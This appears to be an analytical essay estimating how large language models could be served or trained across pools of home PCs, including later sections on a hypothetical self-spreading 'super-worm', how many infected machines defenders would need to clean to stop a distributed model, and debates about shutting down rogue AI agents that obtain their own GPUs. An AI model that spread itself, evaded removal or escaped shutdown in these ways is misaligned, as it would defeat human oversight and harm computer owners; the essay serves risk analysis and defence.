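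Folding@home machines have to communicate less often than machines running a language model. Suppose a work unit takes six hours and involves 50 MB of data. Uploading that at 57 Mb/s takes 7 seconds, or 0.03% of the computing time. In the six-machine chain from the section on Petals, passing on a result takes more than twice as long as computing it. If a Folding@home volunteer switches off the PC, the project loses only a few hours of one machine's work.

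Some language-model work can be split into independent pieces, such as the answers that scattered nodes generated for INTELLECT-2. This work suits a pool like Folding@home's as long as every machine has enough memory for the whole model.

### Bitcoin's hardware and the world's AI chips

Epoch AI uses two other comparisons to estimate how large a decentralized network could become. The first is Bitcoin, whose miners perform about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second. The equipment costs about $30 million for every 10¹⁸ guesses per second, so the whole network is worth roughly $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, over 100 times as many as in the Folding@home example.

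This comparison is about money, because the Bitcoin machines' chips can only do Bitcoin's calculation and are no use for AI. Unlike the owners of home PCs, the owners of these machines bought them to earn an income, and they pay for the electricity with that in mind. At the efficiency that Epoch AI's cost figure assumes, 15 joules for every 10¹² guesses, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts. Bitcoin therefore suggests how much hardware people will assemble when the rewards are high enough, but it is little guide to what somebody could get from computers bought for other purposes.

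The second comparison is the total stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, counting chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The largest single data centre held about 300,000 of these, or less than 2%. Many of the rest may be idle for long periods, and in principle their owners could lend them to a distributed project. Epoch AI thinks such a project could reach only a fraction of them, and that this fraction is hard to determine.

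The relevant fraction is smaller still for a pool of home computers, because companies keep most of these chips in data centres. The 23,000 gaming PCs in the earlier estimate would together match the peak computing power of about 1,150 H100s, or 0.007% of the world's stock.

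## Could a large model be spread over such a pool?

The 23,000 gaming PCs in the last estimate would have about 140 TB of free graphics memory, enough for 280 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. But each PC has only 6 GB free and a home internet connection, so the model's speed depends mostly on how many PCs it has to be spread over.

### The estimate

The estimate assumes that:

- the model has a trillion parameters and takes 500 GB at 4 bits each,
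- a small machine can spare 6 GB of graphics memory and a large one 20 GB (a gaming card with 24 GB, less 4 GB for other uses), and the weights fill all of it,
- every stage takes 50 ms (15 ms of computing, 33 ms of network delay and 2 ms of sending), as in the 70-billion-parameter example,
- a chain serves one conversation and produces one token per pass,
- no machine returns false results.

In a pool of a million PCs, 7% count as small machines. About 0.3% count as large ones, because 3% of Steam users have the graphics card a large machine needs and roughly one PC in ten belongs to a Steam user. On average, a third of these machines are on at any moment.

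| | Small machines (6 GB) | Large machines (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in one chain | 84 | 25 |
| Time per token | 4.2 s | 1.25 s |
| Tokens per day, one conversation | 20,600 | 69,000 |
| Machines for ten copies of each stage | 840 | 250 |
| Time with a full chain, if machines are on half the time | 92% | 98% |
| Suitable PCs in a million | 70,000 | 3,000 |
| On at an average moment | 23,000 | 1,000 |
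| Chains at once | 273 | 40 |
| Tokens per day, whole pool | 5.6 million | 2.8 million |

If the machines were on for only eight hours a day, the small chain would need 17 copies of each stage, or 1,428 machines, to be complete 92% of the time. A pool of a million PCs has more than 800 copies of each stage, so random absences no longer matter, but it would still matter if a whole region's PCs were switched off at night.

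The estimate of 50 ms per stage could be too high, because a mixture-of-experts model uses few of its weights for each token. Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters take up 16 GB, and cards that read 400 GB per second would get through them in 40 ms in total. The estimate allows 1.3 seconds for this across the 84 small machines. Without that time, a token would take 3.0 seconds on the small machines and 0.9 on the large ones. The estimate could also be too low, because Petals' real network of 14 servers took about 86 ms per stage, and its machines were better than most people's. At that speed, a token would take 7.2 seconds on the small machines and 2.2 on the large ones.

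Because computing takes so little of the time, graphics cards matter less for this kind of model than the table suggests. Ordinary main memory could deliver the 16 GB in about 0.3 seconds, so 84 PCs without graphics cards might still produce a token every 3.3 seconds. If six PCs in ten could spare 6 GB of main memory, the pool would have about 2,400 chains instead of 273, but none would be faster because the network delay stays the same.

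A small machine with 6 GB can't hold even one layer of Kimi K2, which takes about 8.4 GB at 4 bits. Petals and BloomBee assign whole layers, so neither could use these machines without changes. New software could split a layer between two machines, because the layer adds up the outputs of the experts it picked. The first machine would add up its share and pass on the partial sum along with the layer's input, which doubles the message to 28 KB and adds 2 ms. A large machine can hold two whole layers, so a chain that doesn't split layers needs about 30 large machines and 1.5 seconds per token.

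### How long an agent would take

At each step of a task, an AI agent writes some text or a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The number of tokens this takes varies greatly between tasks. Suppose a long task takes 250 steps, and in each step the agent writes 400 tokens and reads 400 tokens of results. It then writes 100,000 tokens in total, which is probably low for a model that reasons at length before every step.

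Writing those tokens takes 4.9 days on a chain of small machines and 1.4 days on large ones. Reading adds about five hours on the small chain, because the activations for 400 tokens take 0.8 seconds to send on each hop. Geerling's four Mac Studios, which ran a version of Kimi K2 at 28 tokens per second, would write the same text in an hour.

The gap widens when machines leave. With eight-hour sessions, a chain of 84 small machines loses one every six minutes, or about every 80 tokens. Petals recovers by resending the lost stage's inputs. For a 100,000-token conversation, these come to 1.4 GB and take over three minutes to upload at 57 Mb/s. The chain of small machines would spend more than a third of its time recovering, and the task would take about eight days, compared with a little under two on the large machines.

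The whole pool could work on 273 such tasks at once and produce 5.6 million tokens a day. That is only a little more than twice the output of the four Macs, which cost about $40,000. The comparison depends on giving each chain a single conversation, which wastes most of the chain's computing power.

### Shortening the delay

Three changes would shorten the time for one token. The table applies them to the base estimate.

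| Change | 84 small machines | 25 large machines | What then takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 s | 1.25 s | network delay |
| All machines in one city (5 ms delay) | 1.8 s | 0.55 s | computing |
| Speculative decoding, three tokens per pass | 1.8 s | 0.56 s | network delay |
| Both | 1.0 s | 0.33 s | sending the guesses, computing |
| GPUs with 80 GB each, seven machines | – | 0.35 s | network delay |

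Keeping a chain within one city cuts the time by more than half but leaves fewer machines to choose from. If the largest city held 1% of the pool, on average about 230 suitable machines there would be on at any moment. That is enough for two chains of small machines, but the 10 large machines among them would be too few for even one chain.

Larger GPUs shorten the chain, which would help more than any other change in the table that doesn't need special conditions. Seven data-centre GPUs would hold the weights, but hardly any home PC has one. The largest realistic option is a 24 GB card. Using only these cards would make each chain more than three times as fast but halve the pool's total output, because so few people own them.

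Speculative decoding needs no extra machines. The table assumes eight guesses that take 80 ms to draft, and GPUs that check eight tokens as quickly as one. Song and colleagues measured about three accepted tokens per pass on news summaries and four on school maths problems. Sending more guesses wouldn't help much, however long the chain is. If each guess has a two-in-three chance of being right when all the guesses before it were right, eight guesses yield 2.9 tokens per pass on average, counting the token that the large model always adds, and an unlimited number would yield 3.

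### Many conversations and long prompts

A chain could produce far more in total if it served many conversations at once, but in a chain of 84 small machines the weights fill 500 of the 504 GB of memory, leaving almost no room for the KV caches those conversations would need.

A longer chain of N machines has 6N − 500 GB of room for caches, but the time per pass grows with N, so the output per machine is proportional to

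(6N − 500) ÷ N²

This is highest when N is about 167, where the weights take half of the chain's memory. The pool would then have 137 chains, and each conversation would get a token every 8.4 seconds. If an agent's conversation takes 33 GB of cache (100,000 tokens at the rate of a typical 70-billion-parameter model), each chain has room for 15. The pool would produce 21 million tokens a day, about four times as many as before, but each agent would work at half the speed. Kimi K2 compresses its cache, so it could fit several times as many conversations.

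Short conversations take up much less memory. A chain would have room for about 380 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, and the pool would produce around 540 million tokens a day. Each machine would need to upload at only about 5 Mb/s. Such a pool could sort or summarize a large pile of short documents, as long as nobody needed any particular answer soon.

With long prompts, upload speed becomes the limit. The activations for 10,000 tokens take up 143 MB, which takes 20 seconds per hop to send at 57 Mb/s. If every small machine waits for the whole prompt before passing anything on, the chain takes 28 minutes to read it. Software that sends the prompt in pieces could cut this to about 25 seconds, plus computing time. At 8 Mb/s, the low end of the upload speeds suggested by the Aisuru and KimWolf attacks, each hop takes 2.4 minutes, and without such software the chain would need more than three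 hours.

### Splitting the model by expert

A network could give each machine some of the experts instead of a run of layers. One machine would run the attention steps and keep the KV cache. At each layer, it would send the token's activations to whichever machines hold the chosen experts. In Kimi K2, everything except the routed experts comes to about 11 billion parameters, or 5.5 GB at 4 bits, so one gaming card could do that machine's work.

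The arrangement has an advantage on unreliable machines, because a machine that holds only experts stores nothing about the conversation, and another machine with the same experts can replace it at once. The long resends that took up a third of the chain's time would be needed only when the central machine dropped out.

It doesn't reduce the delay, though. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that DeepSeek v3 has 58 layers with experts and that each needs two exchanges, one to send the tokens out and one to bring the results back. Kimi K2 has 60 such layers, so each token needs 120 trips. At 33 ms each, they take 4.0 seconds, about as long as a token takes on the chain of 84 small machines. Larger machines don't help, because the number of trips depends on the number of layers. Even in data centres, these exchanges take 40–60% of DeepSeek v3's training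 time when they cross from one H100 server to another.

Experts on the same machine can share one copy of a token's activations, so the traffic depends on how many machines hold the experts chosen for that token, as *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) points out. If the software scattered Kimi K2's experts at random over 84 machines, the eight experts chosen in a layer would be on 7.7 different machines on average. The central machine would have to send the activations to all of them and wait for the slowest reply. If one reply in twenty came late, a third of all layers would be delayed.

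Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Edge Inference for Distributed MoE Models with Latency-Optimized Expert Placement*, reduce these trips by storing on each server the experts it uses most. They found that experts can be used very unevenly. In the first layer of Mixtral 8x7B, a model with eight experts per layer, arithmetic problems went mostly to one expert and a word-recognition task to another. Their system responded up to 30.6% faster than earlier ones.

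Most of that gain would disappear on home PCs. Mixtral picks only two experts per layer, and the test had three simulated servers that could each hold a good part of the model. A machine with 6 GB holds about 1% of a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K2 also picks eight experts per layer, and a layer avoids a network trip only if all eight are on the same machine as the token. Even if 90% of the choices were local, 57% of the layers would still need a trip.

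Expert-splitting does worst on long prompts. The central machine has to upload the activations again for every layer, which comes to 8.6 GB for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. At 57 Mb/s, that takes 20 minutes even if each layer's experts are all in one place, and would take two and a half hours if the experts were scattered at random. Sending the prompt in pieces wouldn't help, because all the data leaves through one connection. Published tests provide little evidence about such connections. *Multi-Turn Distributed Inference with Mixture of Experts for 6G Edge--Cloud Networks* (2026), for example, emulates links of 10 to 80 Gb/s, at least 175 times as fast as the average American upload.

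### Why training stops at memory

At 16 bytes per parameter, a small machine can train a full copy of a model with at most 375 million parameters. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update would be 10 MB and upload in under two seconds, so the connection is hardly a concern. But the best amount of training data for a model this size is about 7.5 billion tokens, which a single gaming PC sustaining 20 trillion operations per second could process in ten days, so the other 22,999 machines would add almost nothing useful.

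The machines could instead form chains, as in Pluralis' runs, and train a larger model with its layers split among them. Each machine must then hold at least one layer with its gradients and optimizer state. A 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers needs 5.2 GB per layer, which just fits on a small machine. A 30-billion-parameter model with 60 layers needs 8 GB per layer, which doesn't fit. With Pluralis' hundredfold compression of activations, each machine would upload only about 8 Mb/s, so memory is again the limit.

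The pool has plenty of computing power for a model of that size, at least on paper. Suppose that each card sustains 10 trillion operations per second, a fifth of its rated speed, which is roughly what Pluralis-8B achieved. The 23,000 machines could then train a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, in eight days. Several losses stretch this out:

- *Many copies.* The machines would form 575 chains, each with its own copy of the model. By Epoch AI's rule for the loss from many copies, training would take 27 days. With the lowest value in Rahman's range, 0.15, it would take 52.
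- *Short sessions.* With Pluralis-8B's seven-hour warm-up, a PC that runs for eight hours would do only one hour of useful work, which turns 27 days into seven months and 52 days into more than a year.
- *Compressed activations.* Rahman calculates that, on conservative assumptions, errors from compression leave only 56% of the useful computing in a chain of eight stages. If the loss compounds at the same rate, 40 stages would leave about 5%. Pluralis designed its method to avoid such a build-up, but it has tested it on only seven stages in its best-documented run.

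The pool would have produced a model about as good as Llama 2 13B, which anyone has been able to download since 2023.

Computing power is the first limit for the large machines. Each could hold one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, so 1,000 of them would form 12 chains of 80. At 20 trillion operations per second each, they would need 290 days to do as much computing as it took to train Covenant-72B, or about 15 months with Epoch AI's allowance for 12 copies. Neither kind of machine could train a trillion-parameter model in this way. A single layer of Kimi K2 would need about 270 GB in training, so several machines would have to share it and exchange data over the internet in the middle of every layer.

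Training only some of the experts on each machine looks like a way around the memory limit. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, describe a method of this kind called SPES. Every node trains the shared parts of the model and its own group of experts, while the other experts stay frozen. After a number of steps, the nodes average the shared parts and exchange the experts that each has trained. Epoch AI lists SPES among the methods that split a model's experts across nodes. However, each node still stores the full model, because its text may need any of the experts. What it saves is the gradients and optimizer state of the frozen ones:

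memory with DiLoCo = 4 × (shared + all experts)

memory with SPES = 4 × shared + all experts + 3 × own experts

Here each term counts parameters, and the 4 stands for the weights, the gradients and Adam's two averages. Memory use can fall by at most a factor of four. For a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 nodes, it fell from 55 to 35 GB per node, which is still more than any gaming card has. By the same formula, a machine with 6 GB could train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, even if its memory held only one 32-bit copy of the weights.

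Quality held up in small tests. A one-billion-parameter model trained with SPES on 50 billion tokens averaged 51.0% on eight standard tests, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training and 49.8% for DiLoCo. But each expert learns only from the text on its own node. With 16 nodes, that is about a sixteenth of what it would get in ordinary training, and with thousands of nodes it would be almost none. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by blending similar experts early in training, which raised the average score by two points.

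The nodes in the 2-billion-parameter run had 17 Gb/s connections, about 300 times the average American upload speed, although the run was described as training over the internet. In the 7-billion-parameter run, each node uploaded 9.8 GB per round, which would take 23 minutes from an average American home.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about decentralized training in general. It thinks unreliable machines, mixed hardware and distrust between participants won't stop such training from growing, though it considers these projects unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Its comparison with Folding@home, whose peak speed was about ten times the sustained speed assumed for this pool, counts only operations per second and leaves out memory. A protein simulation fits in the memory of almost any PC, but a layer of a large model doesn't. Rahman's scenarios avoid this problem because each node has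 16 to 50 data-centre chips with at least 1,280 GB of memory in total, more than 200 times what a small machine can spare.

### The argument over "super-worms"

The best-known fear about such pools is that hackers will build a "super-worm", a self-spreading program that runs a very large model on the machines it infects. The network would run several copies of a 405-billion-parameter model in parallel, rewrite its own code whenever antivirus software began to remove it, and decide how to divide its computing between making money and improving itself. People who expect this to happen point out that developers have already trained models on machines spread across the world, and that a household with enough devices can already run a very large model.

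The pool could run several large models at once, as claimed. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 203 GB, so it needs a chain of 34 small machines, which produces a token every 1.7 seconds. The pool could run more than 600 such chains. The comparison with a household is weaker, since a phone, a tablet and a laptop together rarely have even a quarter of the memory this model needs. Geerling's Macs had enough, but they had 1.5 TB.

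One chain would need nearly an hour and a half to read 10,000 tokens of code and write 2,000 tokens of changes, assuming it sends the prompt in one piece. That is slow, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because new antivirus rules take hours or days to reach most computers, and hundreds of chains could each try something different. Whether the model could write changes that work depends on its abilities, not on the limits of the network.

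The weakest part is the idea that the network would improve its own model. By the estimates above, the pool would need months to train a model with 13 billion parameters, one-thirtieth the size of the model it was already running. Smaller adjustments to an existing model take less computing but still need memory for gradients. The training runs that have worked over scattered machines relied on a cluster or on nodes that stayed online for days.

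Some people who fear super-worms conclude that power stations, waterworks and nuclear plants should be taken off the public internet, whatever the details turn out to be. Critics object to disregarding the details, arguing that the people responsible for a plant's safety understand them and that a major decision made without those people could do harm. The numbers partly support the critics, since the danger differs so much between the parts of the scenario. But disconnecting a plant could still be sensible, because ordinary malware, which needs no language model, can also reach a plant that is connected to the internet.

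## Why split a large model when a smaller one fits on one machine?

The chains in the last section took days to finish a long task because every token had to pass through up to 84 home machines. Someone who controlled those machines could avoid the delay by giving each one a smaller model that fits in its memory, or by running the large model on a few GPU servers instead. Splitting a large model across home machines makes sense only if the large model can do much more than the best model that fits on one PC, and if GPU servers aren't available.

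### How fast capable models are shrinking

For the RAND study *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected the scores of over 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each score is a model's average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given score and found their 25th-percentile size. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year (Puri writes "more than 10X" in the abstract and "as much as 10X" in the conclusion). The size also fell for every other score from 30% to 50%, and each of the six tests showed a similar trend by itself.

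The method has several weaknesses. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful model. The measure also depends on which models people upload. For example, if two models with 8 billion parameters and eight with 70 billion reach the score, the model a quarter of the way up the list, ranked by size, has 70 billion. If hobbyists then upload ten modified copies of one of the small models, that figure falls to 8 billion, although nobody has built a smaller capable model. The data are also older than the paper. Puri last opened the cited web pages in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then.

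Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best score on the Intelligence Index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural unit, so a score of 47 doesn't mean 4.7 times the ability. Qwen3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is more relevant to home PCs because it scored 46 and takes only 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight.

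Even smaller models are improving. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks models on a separate scale, the Progress Index. In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, which in April had been one of the two leading open models of its size, scored 254. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit on the small machines in the last section's estimate, which have 6 GB free.

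### How far one-GPU models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming GPU could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had scored 52, so the lag was just under eight months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

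The lag on these tests then seemed to shrink. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba's new model was only one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released no later than early March, had scored 51 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). That makes the lag five or six months, though the comparison is rough because scores on the index had shifted by a point or two in between. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open models of any size trailed closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026. By these measures, open models that fit on one GPU were only a month or two behind the best open models.

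A harder set of tests changed the picture. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis was using version 5 of its index, which includes software engineering, business automation and scientific research done through a computer terminal. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20, well above the median of 11 for comparable models. On what is presumably the same version, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives these scores for larger ones:

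| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 |

In August, Qwen3.8 was one point behind GLM-5.2, and on the new index it is 12 points behind GLM-5.3. The gap grew partly because GLM-5.3 is a newer version. But the older tests had probably become too easy to distinguish these models well, which would also have made the lag in August look shorter than it was. Splitting a model over many machines therefore still makes it possible to run a stronger model than one machine can hold.

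### What the scores leave out

Small models store fewer facts. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B matched a version of GPT-5 on the overall index but scored −42 on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. GPT-5 scored −10, and a 397-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family scored −30. Longer reasoning doesn't close this gap, because a model can't work out a fact it never stored. Large open models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored three of them between −10 and +6 on this test, compared with +20 to +33 for three leading closed models.

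Scores are also a poor guide to how long a model can work without a serious mistake. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives METR's result for Kimi K2, from November 2025, as 58 minutes, or 15 minutes for tasks it completes 80% of the time. The commenter considers this about equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, so Kimi K2 was about nine months behind on this measure. Around the same time, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open models at three months. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and a model small enough for one GPU would probably have done worse.

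Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 250 steps, as in the last section, and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes 78% of such tasks, and one that gets 99% right finishes 8%. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller.

A home PC also runs a slightly worse model than the one in the tests. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds, so home PCs run compressed copies. The laptop article estimates that 4-bit copies of such models score one to three points lower on the older index. It also says that laptops generate text 30–50% more slowly once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens. On a gaming card with 20 GB free, the 4-bit copy leaves only about 5 GB for the KV cache.

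### Three ways to use the same resources

The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the list above, with Qwen3.8 27B. It assumes 4-bit weights, 50 ms per stage as in the earlier estimate, and a single PC that reads its memory at 400 GB per second, the speed assumed earlier for a mid-range card. But the scores are for the models at full precision.

| | Large model split over home PCs | Small model on one PC | Large model on servers |
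|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 46 | 20 | 46 |
| Machines for one copy | 234 with 6 GB free | 1 with 20 GB free | 3 servers with eight H100s each |
| Tokens per second for one conversation | 0.09 | 27 | 31 |
| Time for one index task | 9.6 days | 1.1 hours | 38 minutes |
| If one machine fails | the chain waits for a replacement | only that copy stops | the model stops until someone repairs or replaces the server |
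| What a defender has to find | enough machines to leave one stage without a copy | every copy | the servers |

The task times are based on Artificial Analysis' measurements, which imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro writes about 71,000 tokens per task and Qwen3.8 27B about 110,000. The task times exclude reading and replacing machines that drop out, which would slow the chain far more than the other setups. The server speed is one that commercial providers reach.

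A smaller large model helps the chain, but it would still be slow. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs 46 small machines and scores 33, but it writes about 140,000 tokens per task, which would take the chain 3.7 days. The single PC would be more than 70 times as fast. It would produce 2.3 million tokens a day, about 40% of what the whole pool of 23,000 small machines produced with a trillion-parameter model and one conversation per chain.

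The small model's speed can make up for some of its lower ability. While the chain makes one attempt at a task with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the PC can make about 200. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. But this requires independent attempts and a way to recognize the right result. A program can often check whether code passes a test, but a long report is harder to check. Extra attempts also don't help with tasks that the small model can never do.

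For many harmful purposes, a small model may be enough. Puri estimated the computing needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, basing their size on past cases and assuming models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017, would have covered even the highest estimates. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such models could carry out the campaigns. But where they can, an attacker has no reason to split a large model over hundreds of machines.

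Splitting a large model suits only someone who has many home machines, can't get servers, needs a more capable model than one GPU can run, and can wait days for results.

### Is a large model easier to remove than malware?

Ordinary malware is often only a few megabytes and runs on almost any computer, so one surviving copy can be enough for it to spread again. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB and needs fast memory. Some people therefore expect a large model to be much easier to remove. Defenders could concentrate on the machines that can run it, and a machine holding 6 GB of the model can't do anything with its fragment.

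For a model split over home PCs, the argument holds only if the network is small. The last section estimated that 1,428 small machines, each on for eight hours a day, would form a full chain 92% of the time. The table applies the same availability formula after defenders clean a random share of the machines, both for that network and for one of all 70,000 suitable PCs in a pool of a million.

| Share of machines cleaned | Full chain, 1,428 machines | Full chain, 70,000 machines |
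|---|---|---|
| none | 92% of the time | practically always |
| 25% | 53% | practically always |
| 50% | 2% | practically always |
| 90% | never | practically always |
| 98% | never | 73% |
| 99% | never | 0.5% |

If defenders clean half of the small network, the model stops almost completely. The large network has over 800 copies of each stage, so it keeps running until defenders have cleaned about 98% of it. Its output falls much sooner, because the number of chains shrinks in proportion to the number of machines.

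A defender who could read a lookup table like the one Petals uses could clean the machines that hold one particular stage, instead of choosing machines at random. That would be 17 machines in the small network and about 830 in the large one.

In either case the model may run again. If the weights are public, a surviving machine can download the missing stage, and 6 GB takes under three minutes at the average American download speed. After losing 99% of its machines, the large network would still have about 230 online on average, enough for two chains once they had rearranged themselves. To prevent even one chain, defenders would have to clean over 99.6% of the pool, leaving fewer than about 250 machines.

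A small model that runs whole on each PC is harder to eliminate than a large one split across many. About 3,000 PCs in a million have enough graphics memory for Qwen3.8 27B. If defenders cleaned 99% of them, the remaining 30 would each run the model as well as before. Defenders do have fewer PCs to search, because they can ignore the 997,000 that can't run the model. The model also takes up 15 GB of graphics memory and keeps the GPU busy, so a PC's owner may notice that games stutter. But many people run the same models by choice, so finding one doesn't prove an infection.

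Monitoring computing power wouldn't reveal small models either. Puri found that ordinary research and business uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, need more computing power than the harmful campaigns in the study. A rule strict enough to block the campaigns would also block that work.

A large model on servers is the easiest to stop once somebody has found it. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only three servers, and a hosting company can cut off a customer within minutes. Finding the servers is harder because each draws only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, so the grid data and satellite images that Rahman describes for frontier data centres wouldn't reveal them. The machines may not even be in a data centre, since Geerling's four Macs would just about hold the model's 1.4 TB. Defenders would have to rely more on the records of companies that sell or rent out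 GPUs. Whoever ran the model could also start again on other servers with a new copy of the weights.

### The dispute over shutting down rogue models

People who discuss AI risk online disagree about how hard it would be to shut down AI agents that obtained their own GPUs and ran without human control. They mostly discuss servers, since a model that could pay for good hardware would have little use for home PCs.

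Those who think it would be hard point out that GPUs are already scattered around the world and that many sellers and rental companies check little about their customers. Even if several governments tightened their rules, one country with looser ones would be enough. They also argue that hacker groups and insurgencies have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them. But one of them doubts that rogue agents could ever hold as much as 5% of the world's GPUs, and expects their position to get worse as governments control new chips more carefully.

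Their critics reply that an operation becomes easier to detect as it does more work. They think it would be hard to stop the agents from getting money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing. The agents would also have far less hardware than the large AI companies, so they would fall behind unless those companies slowed down. And if governments could agree on a slowdown, they could probably also agree to restrict the agents' access to GPUs.

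One person on the other side accepts that this would reduce the danger but doubts it would remove it, because autonomous agents, unlike human projects, don't need employees, who are easier to trace. The same person guesses that powerful agents at large could make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to succeed. Nobody in the exchange had measured how easy such agents would be to find, so both sides argue mostly from analogy.

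Another dispute concerns small models. One writer fears that somebody could adapt a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters to spread by itself, like ILOVEYOU, the email worm that infected millions of computers in 2000. The writer argues that nobody could undo the spread once enough copies existed, and compares this to early bacteria releasing oxygen, which poisoned other living things and permanently changed the atmosphere. The argument applies to a model that runs whole on each machine, because each copy can keep running without the others.

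A commenter replied that the necessary skills may come only with size. On one reading of METR's work, a model would need to succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours or more before it could survive and spread by itself. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, reached 58 minutes on this measure in late 2025. Newer models do better, and the 40-hour figure is uncertain. A worm that only had to copy itself might also need less skill than one that had to earn money and avoid removal as well.
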